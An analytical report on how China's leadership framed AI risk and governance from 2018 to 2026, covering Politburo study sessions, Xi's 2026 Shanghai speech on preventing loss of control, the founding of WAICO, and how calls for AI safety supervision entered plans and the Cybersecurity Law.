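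Xi's vocabulary comes from the management of public emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing for DigiChina, found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. The Third Plenum Decision had called for monitoring, early warning and risk control in biosafety, and in April 2025 Xi applied almost the same list to AI. This supports Sheehan's view that the leadership had come to group AI with large-scale public hazards, though it doesn't show which hazards the leaders feared from AI.

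The readout uses "controllable" in two senses. In the paragraph on chips, *zizhu kekong* means free of dependence on foreign suppliers. The paragraph on risk uses the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", which in its early years, by Sheehan's reading, was mainly about sovereign control. That reading is harder to apply here, because Xi had already dealt with dependence on foreigners three paragraphs earlier and put the phrase at the end of a sentence on warnings and emergencies. It more likely means that people should be able to control the systems. The readout does not specify whether that includes a highly capable AI resisting control or only an ordinary product misbehaving.

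On 15 April Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. AI was the only technology he named in his paragraph on technological change. According to Concordia AI, he wrote that AI could reshape civilisation, global power and how societies are governed, and that advanced countries were maliciously blocking others from catching up. He ended with the same standing phrase. Concordia AI took this to suggest concern about loss of control, but a slogan is weak evidence for that.

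Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, was much more explicit. He argued in February, in a journal run by the *People's Daily*, that the state should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. His essay shows that the Party press was willing to publish such an argument before the Politburo met, though Lu does not speak for the leadership.

### What had changed since 2018

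The Politburo held its first session on AI on 31 October 2018, a little over a year after the State Council issued its AI development plan. That session covered most of the themes in the 2025 speech: basic theory, Chinese control of core technologies, China's abundant data and large market, and training talent. The two sessions differ most clearly on risk and on the rest of the world.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
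|---|---|---|
| Subject | The state of AI development and its trends | Strengthening AI development and supervision |
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Description of risk | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| What officials should protect | The people's interests and national security | Not stated |
| Work on rules | Study legal, ethical and social questions; establish and improve laws and ethics | Speed up laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines |
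| Systems to build against risk | None named | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Aim | Safe, reliable and controllable AI | The same |
| Rest of the world | A competition in science and technology | Competition, together with aid and shared rules |

The safety passages in the 2018 and 2025 readouts are each two sentences long, or about 75 words in English translation. The rest of the speech was much shorter in 2025, so safety took up a larger share of the text. The passage also got its own paragraph, whereas in 2018 it came near the end of a long one on using AI in hospitals, elder care, city management and public security. Wagner and Zhou thought it unusual for safety to get a whole paragraph, since high-level documents often give the subject a sentence or two, but this paragraph is no longer than that.

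The content of those 75 words changed more. In 2018 Xi asked for analysis of risks and research on legal and ethical questions, which are early-stage requests. In 2025 he no longer called for research and wanted the rules sooner. He also no longer mentioned national security, which in 2018 had appeared right beside "safe, reliable and controllable", consistent with Sheehan's account of what the phrase meant then. Xi may still have thought of AI in those terms in 2025, since Party doctrine by then described AI security as part of national security, but the newer text gives less support to a reading confined to national security.

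The 2025 readout is also less technical than the one from 2018, which listed deep learning, human-machine cooperation and autonomous operation among the features of the new AI. The 2025 text does not mention large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT), generative AI, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. This omission is striking after seven years of rapid change, and it became one of the main points of disagreement among analysts of the session.

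### How analysts read it

Many of the first reports barely treated the session as a statement about safety. The Reuters report carried by Business Recorder opened with Xi's pledge of "self-reliance and self-strengthening" and placed it in the context of competition with the United States. In January, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that it said was trained on less advanced chips and at lower cost than Western rivals. The report noted that this had challenged the belief that American sanctions were holding China back. Xi's call for rules and an emergency response system appeared near the end of the report.

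CSET's short summary above its translation follows a similar order: superiority in AI, domestic chips and software, faster science, and then risk, which it introduces with "However".

Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, pointed out that no other scientific or technological subject had received two study sessions. In *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), it argued that DeepSeek's success had moved AI to the top of the technology agenda. It expected a wave of central and local support, with much waste, because local officials afraid of missing out would back local companies regardless of their prospects. Its list of Xi's demands includes regulations and standards but omits the warning and emergency systems. That emphasis was probably right for a client deciding where to invest, and five of the six paragraphs support it.

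Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, asked a group of specialists for their views and published them as *Forum*. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute gave the reading closest to the Reuters account. He took the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls and to a growing belief in China that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it for a decisive advantage. On this view, Xi worried most about falling behind. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, accepted that the controls mattered but saw the session as an example of governments everywhere trying to protect themselves against economic and geopolitical shocks.

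The contributors who focused on risk disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's words on "unprecedented" risks his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Singer expected regulation to follow soon because the speech also named specific measures. He thought that the session lent credibility to the new safety association, CnAISDA, and that China's AI safety movement, though still a minority, was gaining influence.

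Wagner and Zhou agreed that no Chinese leader had previously called AI's risks unprecedented. But they concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position, because the standing phrase dated from 2018 and the plenum had already called for supervision. They also doubted that rules would arrive sooner, because the agencies writing China's AI standards already had detailed work plans. Concordia AI was a little more hopeful in its own newsletter, writing that the wording might point to faster work on standards or regulations. It described the mention of the three systems as one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document to date.

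Helen Toner, then a director at CSET, was struck by how little the message had changed given how much the technology had. She cited the absence of terms such as "large language models" and "AGI", and the choice of a lecturer from an older school of machine learning. She acknowledged that the leaders were clearly aware of recent developments, given the work under way on rules for generative AI. But she said they seemed not to want those developments to be central in their public statements, "and perhaps in their own thinking as well".

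The word "unprecedented" is weaker evidence for Singer's view than it first appears, because Xi also applied it to AI's opportunities, and drafters can easily pair risks with opportunities this way without any new fear. The call for monitoring, warning and response is better evidence, because it gives officials something to build and was not copied from earlier AI texts, as drafters would normally do. Xi also used the formula again in Shanghai in July 2026, in a speech printed by the People's Daily (2026). Singer's point about CnAISDA has less support, because the readout mentions no institution.

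Toner's argument from silence is also limited. Four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre with a strong focus on large models, a visit that Concordia AI described as a follow-up to the meeting. He was evidently interested in large models, though the readout does not name them. The drafters may have left them out only because they preferred general terms, which date less quickly and leave ministries more discretion.

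Two contributors to the forum drew opposite conclusions about AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China's leaders believed they could win the competition with the United States by using AI across the economy, without racing towards AGI. She cited the emphasis on applications and a "whole-of-nation" approach in which the state organises and supplies resources but leaves breakthroughs to the market. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute started from Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in science. The term had been spreading in the Party press, sometimes in the grand sense that American AI companies give it, and she concluded that policymakers tacitly favoured AGI as long as it was useful and had basic safeguards.

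The readout supports Loke's interpretation better than Costigan's. It repeatedly mentions applications, and "paradigm" in Xi's sentence refers to how scientists do research, not how capable AI should become. Costigan may still be right about the policymakers, since they could plan to spread AI through the economy without opposing AGI. The question matters for safety because officials who expect AI to match human ability would design warning systems for different events than officials who expect only useful tools.

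According to Concordia AI, the paragraph on diplomacy was the first time the Chinese government had called AI a "global public good". Singer thought Xi had borrowed the term from a statement that scientists issued in Venice in 2024 after an international meeting on AI safety, and he took this as a sign that foreign ideas about safety could enter Chinese policy. But the Chinese phrase is *guoji gonggong chanpin*, "international public good", and Xinhua's English translators wrote "global", so the resemblance may come partly from the translation. Toner had a simpler explanation for the space given to the Global South, that China saw an opening as the United States withdrew from international leadership.

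### Later sessions

The Politburo announced no third study session on AI in the next fifteen months, according to an official list of sessions on the *People's Daily* website, which runs to April 2026, and Xinhua's report of the 27th session, held that July.

| Session | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 21st | 30 June 2025 | Party rules on officials' conduct |
| 22nd | 29 September 2025 | Making religion in China more Chinese |
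| 23rd | 28 November 2025 | Governing the online environment |
| 24th | 30 January 2026 | Future industries |
| 25th | 28 April 2026 | Preventing and relieving disasters |
| 26th | Not announced | Not announced |
| 27th | 30 July 2026 | Modernising defence and the armed forces |

The January 2026 session on future industries came closest to the subject. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave the lecture, and Xi told officials to balance development and security, find effective ways to regulate, and guard against "related risks". He wanted the new industries to be both lively and well managed. However, the readout does not mention AI, and the only risk it describes is the commercial one that such industries take a long time to grow and may fail in the market. It also does not mention the monitoring and warning systems from the April 2025 session.

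The November 2025 session was about the internet. Beijing Institute of Technology's collection of Party study texts, *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), gives the readout's headline, which calls for lasting mechanisms to govern the online environment and keep cyberspace clean. This is the Party's older concern with what people see and post online rather than with the dangers of AI systems themselves.

Nobody outside the leadership can say what the Politburo studied at its 26th session. The session must have taken place between late April and late July 2026, because the numbering skips from 25 to 27. The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the Party, reported in *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026) that state media had never announced it. The official list also skips the 13th session, in the spring of 2024, so the lack of an announcement is no reason to suppose that the subject was AI.

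The State Council also holds study sessions, and it held one on AI under Premier Li Qiang on 11 February 2026. Li called for a comprehensive push in innovation, industry and applications, according to China Daily's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

On 30 July 2026, the day of the defence session, the Politburo held an ordinary meeting on the economy and set the tasks for the second half of the year. *People's Daily* reported that one of them was to "improve the AI governance system". The phrase came third in its sentence, after carrying out "AI Plus", the programme for spreading AI through the economy, and developing new forms of the "intelligent economy".

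## What leaders told foreign audiences, from Davos in 2025 to Shanghai in 2026

Xi was instructing Chinese officials at the April 2025 study session. When China's leaders raised AI's risks with foreigners, they also wanted something, usually shared rules, a larger Chinese role in writing them, and fewer American restrictions. The speakers became more senior over time. A vice premier discussed the risks at Davos in January 2025, the premier discussed them in Shanghai that July, and Xi gave the Shanghai speech himself a year later.

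### A "gray rhino" at Davos

Ding Xuexiang, the senior vice premier, who sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He warned that if countries let "this reckless competition" continue, the world would see a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the warning in a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI.

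In those words, Ding located the danger in countries racing each other and did not mention what AI systems themselves might do. Many AI safety researchers share his worry, because a laboratory or government that fears falling behind has a reason to skip tests. But as a Chinese vice premier, Ding had another reason to call the competition reckless. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and those restrictions would be harder to defend to anyone who agreed that rivalry was the problem.

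Ding said China was willing to join discussions on "robust rules" under the United Nations, with all countries and the relevant international organisations, so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's Box". He did not propose a draft, a date or a new body. MIRI took the words from a C-SPAN video, so the English is probably an interpreter's, and "reckless" is weak evidence of Ding's own wording.

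### Li Qiang's plan and his proposal for an organisation

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second to Xi in the Standing Committee, gave the keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He said, "No matter how technology evolves, it should be under human control," in the translation in Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. He called AI a "new growth engine" and complained that its governance was fragmented. He asked countries to coordinate their policies and standards and to agree on a global framework as soon as possible.

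The conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by pairing unprecedented opportunities with unprecedented risks, repeating to a foreign audience the pairing Xi had used before the Politburo in April. Its safety passage calls for risk assessments, testing and evaluation of AI, sharing of information about threats, and, in the official English, "a widely recognized safety governance framework". This is more detailed than anything in Li's quoted remarks. As a conference document, the plan does not bind any government, including China's.

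One English translation of the plan says AI "can also be" an international public good, while another, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says it already "is" one. The first version fits Li's request because it leaves countries with something to do before everyone benefits.

Li's other offer was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ding had spoken of talks under the UN, but China was now proposing a separate body. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. At the same conference Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks.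 Its purpose would be safety, whereas Ma was describing an organisation for AI cooperation in general.

Xi then raised the subject with other leaders on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. He promoted the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and asked that AI develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. WAICO's founding agreement later used the same three adjectives. He said little about risk beyond the word "safe". *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, includes the speech in its account of how WAICO came about.

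### Xi's keynote of July 2026

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called his WAIC speech one of his most significant public interventions on AI. She noted that he had given his richest earlier speeches on the subject behind closed doors, at Politburo study sessions. The full text of the WAIC speech was published in Chinese and in official English.

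In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) began with questions he thought humanity had to answer. The first was "How to get along with thinking machines?" The others were about security when algorithms take part in decisions, about ethics, and about the widening gap between countries. He then made four points.

The first was about growth, with Xi wanting countries to share technology, encourage open source and use AI across the economy. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found the endorsement of open source notable because people had begun to doubt that Chinese companies would keep giving away their best models. Training them costs more each year, and the more powerful a model is, the riskier it is to let anyone download it. She concluded that Xi was not ready to give up open source, whose popularity abroad could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.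 Xi did not explain how open source fits with his second point, on control, given that a developer can no longer correct a model or switch it off once people have copied it to their own computers.

Xi's second point was about risk. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and governments should take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks", in Chinese *neisheng* (arising from within) and *yansheng* (derived), but he gave no examples of either. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". Arcesati thought the distinction between inherent and secondary risks might show concern about flaws in the models' design, as opposed to misuse, and the word *neisheng* allows that reading.

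Immediately afterwards, in the same paragraph, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". Xi named no country, but Chinese diplomats usually object to American export controls in these terms. By raising the objection in that paragraph, he made removing such barriers part of what he meant by safe AI. The complaint is also awkward for Beijing because its own national security doctrine covers AI.

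The third point was that AI should not erode the world's cultures. In the fourth, Xi called for "true multilateralism" and an important role for the UN, and said countries should align their strategies, rules and technical standards. He also wanted help for poorer countries, to avoid a "new historical injustice".

Turning to China's own record, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. He said in Chinese that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重), but the official English translation is that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A foreign reader could think this puts safety first, while a Chinese official would recognise the usual balance between two goals. The translators also replaced "reliable" with "secure" in the standing phrase "safe, reliable and controllable".

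Xi's pledges were all to developing countries, and to be met within five years:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars
- centres for applying AI, set up with six groupings of countries in Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS
- the use in 30 countries of MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather

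These can save lives and train engineers. None of them is about testing AI models or keeping them under control.

### The line on loss of control

Near the end, Xi said that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the official English version. These words drew the most attention from people who work on AI safety.

The Chinese version links the speed of the technology to the safeguards more closely than the English does. Xi used the pattern "the more this, the more that" to say that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against *shikong*, loss of control. In Chinese, he was telling governments that protection has to keep up with capability, although he did not propose slowing the technology to make this easier.

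*Shikong* is an everyday word that Chinese speakers use for a skidding car, a fire or an epidemic. Xi did not specify what would escape control or how. He may have meant an AI system that resists its operators, or a technology that spreads faster than officials can regulate it. The first meaning is more plausible here than it would be in a speech about fake videos, because Xi began with thinking machines and asked for AI to stay under human control.

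Arcesati called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. By her account, he had warned about future technologies in general at the Politburo's January 2026 session on future industries, though the published readout refers only vaguely to "related risks".

Chinese diplomats had gone further years earlier. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, the ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records. The difference in 2026 was that Xi himself was speaking. Drafters of Party documents take guidance from his words even when he is addressing foreigners, while an ambassador's speech gives a ministry in Beijing little to act on.

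Summaries of the speech give the line different prominence. In the speech, it comes after the four points. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a short English report for foreign readers, covers the points but omits the line. MIRI puts it first, under the statement that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". That is a fair inference from his call to prevent loss of control, but it goes further than what he said. MIRI also quotes his second point without the sentence on national security.

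### How the wording on risk changed

The leadership's main statements on AI risk attributed to Xi are the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the April 2025 readout and the July 2026 speech.

| | Initiative, October 2023 | Readout, April 2025 | Speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Foreign governments | Chinese officials | Foreign leaders and the Chinese public |
| Description of risk | "Unpredictable risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | "Inherent and secondary risks" |
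| Human control | Developers should keep AI "under human control" | Only the standing phrase, "safe, reliable and controllable" | AI "always under human control", and the standing phrase |
| Means | Testing and assessment by level of risk | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | The same three, with laws |
| Loss of control | Not named | Not named | "Measures to forestall loss of control" |
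| Complaint about other countries | "Exclusive groups" that hold back others' AI | None | Overstretched national security |

Xi's 2026 speech largely reuses earlier language. The line on human control is the same in Chinese as in 2023, and the monitoring, warning and response systems come from the 2025 readout. By joining the two, Xi shifted responsibility for keeping AI under human control from its developers to governments, which were to build the systems for that purpose. He also added a mention of loss of control and a distinction between inherent and secondary risks.

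In 2026, Xi no longer called the risks unprecedented. He used that word for the pace of innovation and introduced the dangers more mildly, as "challenges to governance". Based on the adjectives alone, an analyst could argue that he had become less worried. Xi also did not repeat the 2023 request for testing by level of risk, although testing before release is the measure most likely to catch a dangerous model early.

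Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, gave more weight to where safety came in the speech. Leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks or mention it in a brief list, but here it was the second of four points. Xi had also given it more attention a few days earlier, at a national science and technology conference. Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributed it to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as distant and regulate applications instead. That became harder as Chinese companies approached the frontier.

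Her explanation fits the timing, since the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model during the same conference. If she is right, the shift would also be more durable, because it depends on what Chinese laboratories can now build rather than on the mood of one speech.

Xi himself has now raised loss of control in public, so officials and scientists in China can quote him when they ask for money or rules to prevent it. But the changes do not show which danger he fears. Arcesati found it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay in which, on her reading, human control also includes preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI. Someone with that view could worry about loss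 of control even if every AI system did exactly what its makers intended.

### What WAICO is, and whether safety is part of its work

In Shanghai, Xi presented WAICO as a milestone in the history of AI. Representatives of 29 countries had signed its founding agreement the day before, on 16 July 2026. Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

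The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Neither the United States nor any European Union member was among them. By 9 November the number of countries had risen from 29 to 38.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. The last of the agreement's four purposes is to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The other three are to develop AI for everyone's benefit, widen cooperation on fair terms, and close the gap in access. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI, which excludes weapons.

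The article on WAICO's functions is less promising for safety. WAICO will match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members build up their abilities, encourage open source, and work with the UN and other organisations. It will also align "governance rules and technical standards", which could include safety standards. But Magliveras lists no power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or investigate an accident.

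A Council of all members makes decisions, supported by a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council should decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting are enough. With 29 members the quorum is 20, so if all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision (Magliveras puts the figure at 13). Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, as long as this does not distort the organisation's purposes. Members can leave with a year's notice.

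The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras worries about the low number, because two members would then make a quorum and WAICO could start as a nearly bilateral arrangement. China was the first country to ratify. Its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce principles that legally bind its members without a further treaty, and that the UN could hardly ignore them, since its own AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, can't make binding rules. Chinese state media have told prospective members almost the opposite. Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported, without naming its sources, that WAICO is a platform for exchange and that joining it will not put unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. This is reassuring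 for a government that wants AI quickly and cheaply, but it also makes strict safety rules unlikely, because they would constrain that development.

The same account lists international cooperation on training and access as the organisation's first priority, followed by joint projects in science and industry and support for the UN's role in governance. Safety is one of WAICO's stated purposes but so far is not part of its announced programme. It has no heading of its own, and the technical and ethical guidelines that Ma Zhaoxu had put first in 2025 are missing, although members are to share best practice. In November China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs likewise described the focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

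### Openness to coordination, or a bid for influence

MIRI reads the speeches as evidence that China wants to coordinate with other countries on the dangers of AI, and has signalled this since at least 2017. Its best argument is that the speeches are consistent. An ambassador, Vice Premier Ding, the premier and Xi have all called for international rules, and all but Ding have said publicly that people must keep control. The speeches are a good answer to any American official who says that talking to Beijing about these risks is pointless because Beijing doesn't recognise them.

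These statements are a weaker guide to what China would agree to. MIRI's collection mixes statements by Xi with the opinions of individual scientists, who can't commit the government to anything.

Press reports and several China specialists saw China's AI diplomacy in the summer of 2026 mainly as a contest for influence. Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026) stressed the friendly tone, but Vaid described the diplomacy as meant to challenge American dominance. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called WAICO a push to shape AI rules from outside the UN system.

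That last description needs qualifying, because António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He presumably did not see it as an attack on the UN. However, the 2023 initiative had supported discussions within the UN on an international body to govern AI, and China instead built a separate organisation in Shanghai.

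Schaefer, the most direct, called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese models, chips and software. She thought Xi was betting that the offer would attract countries that can't afford the best American models and had no part in setting up the existing institutions. Standards matter to this reading because a country that builds its systems to Chinese specifications will find Chinese products easier to buy. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, shows how the project looked to some of those who joined. It lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open source.

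Johanna Costigan, who edits for DigiChina, agreed that Beijing was seeking support outside the West. She thought the appeal would work better than Washington expects, since most countries have no frontier AI lab of their own. But she doubted that China would keep its promise to respect other cultures when its own politics were at stake, and cited Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to depend less on Chinese models.

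The offers support Schaefer's reading. If Beijing's first aim were to prevent loss of control over frontier AI, it would most need to work with the United States, which trains many of the strongest models and is not in WAICO. One would also expect it to offer something like shared test results or a duty to report serious accidents. The closest offer was the Action Plan's line about sharing information on threats, which Xi did not repeat in his pledges a year later. China instead promised training, technology and weather warnings to countries that mostly do not build frontier models but vote at the UN and choose whose AI to buy.

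The words on safety can still be sincere. Lu suggested that the two aims support each other, because a country that wants to lead on AI must show it understands what others fear. In 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including researchers and former heads of state, had called for binding international red lines on AI, and a leader who wants their support has reason to talk about control. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or merely opportunistic, but listed safety as one of the few subjects where Chinese and American interests may begin to overlap.

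Schaefer's test for WAICO was whether a broader range of countries would sign. CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more signed in the last two days of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

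## How the call for AI safety supervision entered five-year plans and law

Xi's remarks in Shanghai place no duty on Chinese AI companies. To create one, the call for AI safety supervision had to pass through China's domestic system, from Party document to state plan to statute. It entered a statute in October 2025, fifteen months after the Third Plenum, but the provision places duties only on the state.

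### From the Fourth Plenum to the 15th Five-Year Plan

The Central Committee's Fourth Plenum, held from 20 to 23 October 2025, adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030 (Party study reader, Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, 2025). Xi led the drafting group, and his deputies included Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang, as he told the plenum in remarks that Fujian province's drug regulator (2026) reprinted. Li and Ding, who had raised AI's risks in Shanghai and Davos, therefore helped oversee the recommendations.

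The recommendations treat AI mainly as something to invent and spread. They devote one sentence to governance, calling on officials to "strengthen AI governance" and to improve the relevant laws and regulations, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines. Xi had listed the same four kinds of rule, in the same order, to the Politburo in April, but the recommendations omit the rest of his sentence, which covered monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They also use "governance" where the Third Plenum had used "safety supervision". The Third Plenum's instruction stands until 2029 whether or not later texts repeat it, so the recommendations do not retreat from it, but they do not make it more precise either.

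The part on national security also lists AI among the newer fields where the state must build up its capacity to protect itself, along with data, biology, outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions. The Party's 2024 study guide had left AI off its list of such fields, so the Central Committee gave AI a firmer place in the doctrine by including it. The Committee did not specify the danger, so national security capacity in AI could mean defending against an enemy's AI, managing without foreign chips, or stopping a model that its operators can no longer control.

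The recommendations bind the officials who draft the state's plan, which the NPC approved on 12 March 2026. Ma (2026) explains in *The Xi Doctrine Zeros in on “High-Quality Development” for China’s Economic Future* that the careers of officials at every level of government depend on how well they carry out the plan. A company can't break the plan as it can break a law, but the plan will affect it if local officials start handing out subsidies to meet a target.

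Ma says the plan's central idea is "high-quality" development, meaning growth from higher productivity, the opposite of the crude growth that the Party's study guide had rejected. But an official can use AI to raise productivity without addressing its dangers, so the principle alone doesn't lead to supervision.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry responsible for economic planning, described its work on AI for the plan period at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering AI's "full life cycle", according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026). If officials take those words literally, the standards would apply from a model's training onwards, before the public can use it. NDRC officials also said at the press conference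 that they would spread AI further through industry to create new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

### AI Plus: dates for adoption, none for safety

AI Plus, the programme for spreading the use of AI, began at the leadership's annual economic conference in December 2024, and for some months it was mostly a slogan for rallying officials and investors. In August 2025 the State Council issued a detailed policy covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy is an "opinion", a type of document that directs ministries and local governments but sets no penalties for companies.

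It contains both adoption targets and safety provisions.

| What the policy asks for | Measure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Use of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications | Over 70 percent | 2027 |
| The same | Over 90 percent | 2030 |
| An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" | None | 2035 |
| Protection against opaque models, invented answers and algorithmic discrimination | None | None |
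| Systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | None | None |
| Better safety assessment and registration of AI | None | None |
| Progress on legislation for AI's "healthy development" | None | None |

The safety provisions have some substance. The fifth row repeats Xi's April instruction almost exactly, so the State Council had passed it on to every ministry and province within four months. The policy also lists faults in AI models, which the April readout did not. But these are faults of everyday products, such as a chatbot that invents a legal case or a hiring system that rejects women. The policy doesn't discuss models that deceive their developers or escape their control.

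An official who reads the whole table will probably work hardest on the first two rows. Ma describes how Chinese officials chased GDP growth for decades because their superiors judged them by that single, clear number. Ninety percent adoption is the same kind of number. By contrast, a province can report that it has built a warning system even if the system is poor, and nobody will know it is poor until something goes wrong.

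The targets may prove too ambitious anyway. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, argued that Beijing was reusing a method from the mid-2010s, when the government announced "Internet Plus" and private investors paid for most of the experiments. By 2025 that money had become scarce. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in early 2025, and the second quarter's $4.7 billion was the lowest in a decade. Investors in AI also need more patience than investors in food delivery apps did, because a hospital may take years to fit a model to its own records and procedures. Singer expected most projects to stall before then.

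If he is right, fewer people will encounter the everyday faults that the policy lists. But a shortfall in adoption would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of the most capable models, because a handful of laboratories can build them whether or not factories and local governments ever reach 90 percent.

### What the Cybersecurity Law says

The call for AI safety supervision entered law through an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which was first enacted in 2016 and is the core of China's network security legislation. The NPC's Standing Committee passed the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The vote came five days after the Fourth Plenum closed, too soon for the plenum's recommendations to have caused it. The Third Plenum's clause and Xi's speech in April are more likely sources.

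The amendment's new Article 20 is the law's first clause on AI, according to Caixin Global (2025). Most of it promises state support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power. Under the article, the state also improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision", in the law firm Haynes Boone's translation. The Chinese term for "safety supervision", *anquan jianguan*, is the same one used in the Third Plenum's clause.

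The Party's clause had called for officials to *establish* a supervision *system*, but Article 20 has the state *strengthen* supervision and does not mention a system. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* quotes a version from the lawmakers' discussion in which supervision had its own phrase: the state would "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision". The final text puts supervision in the same phrase as monitoring and assessment.

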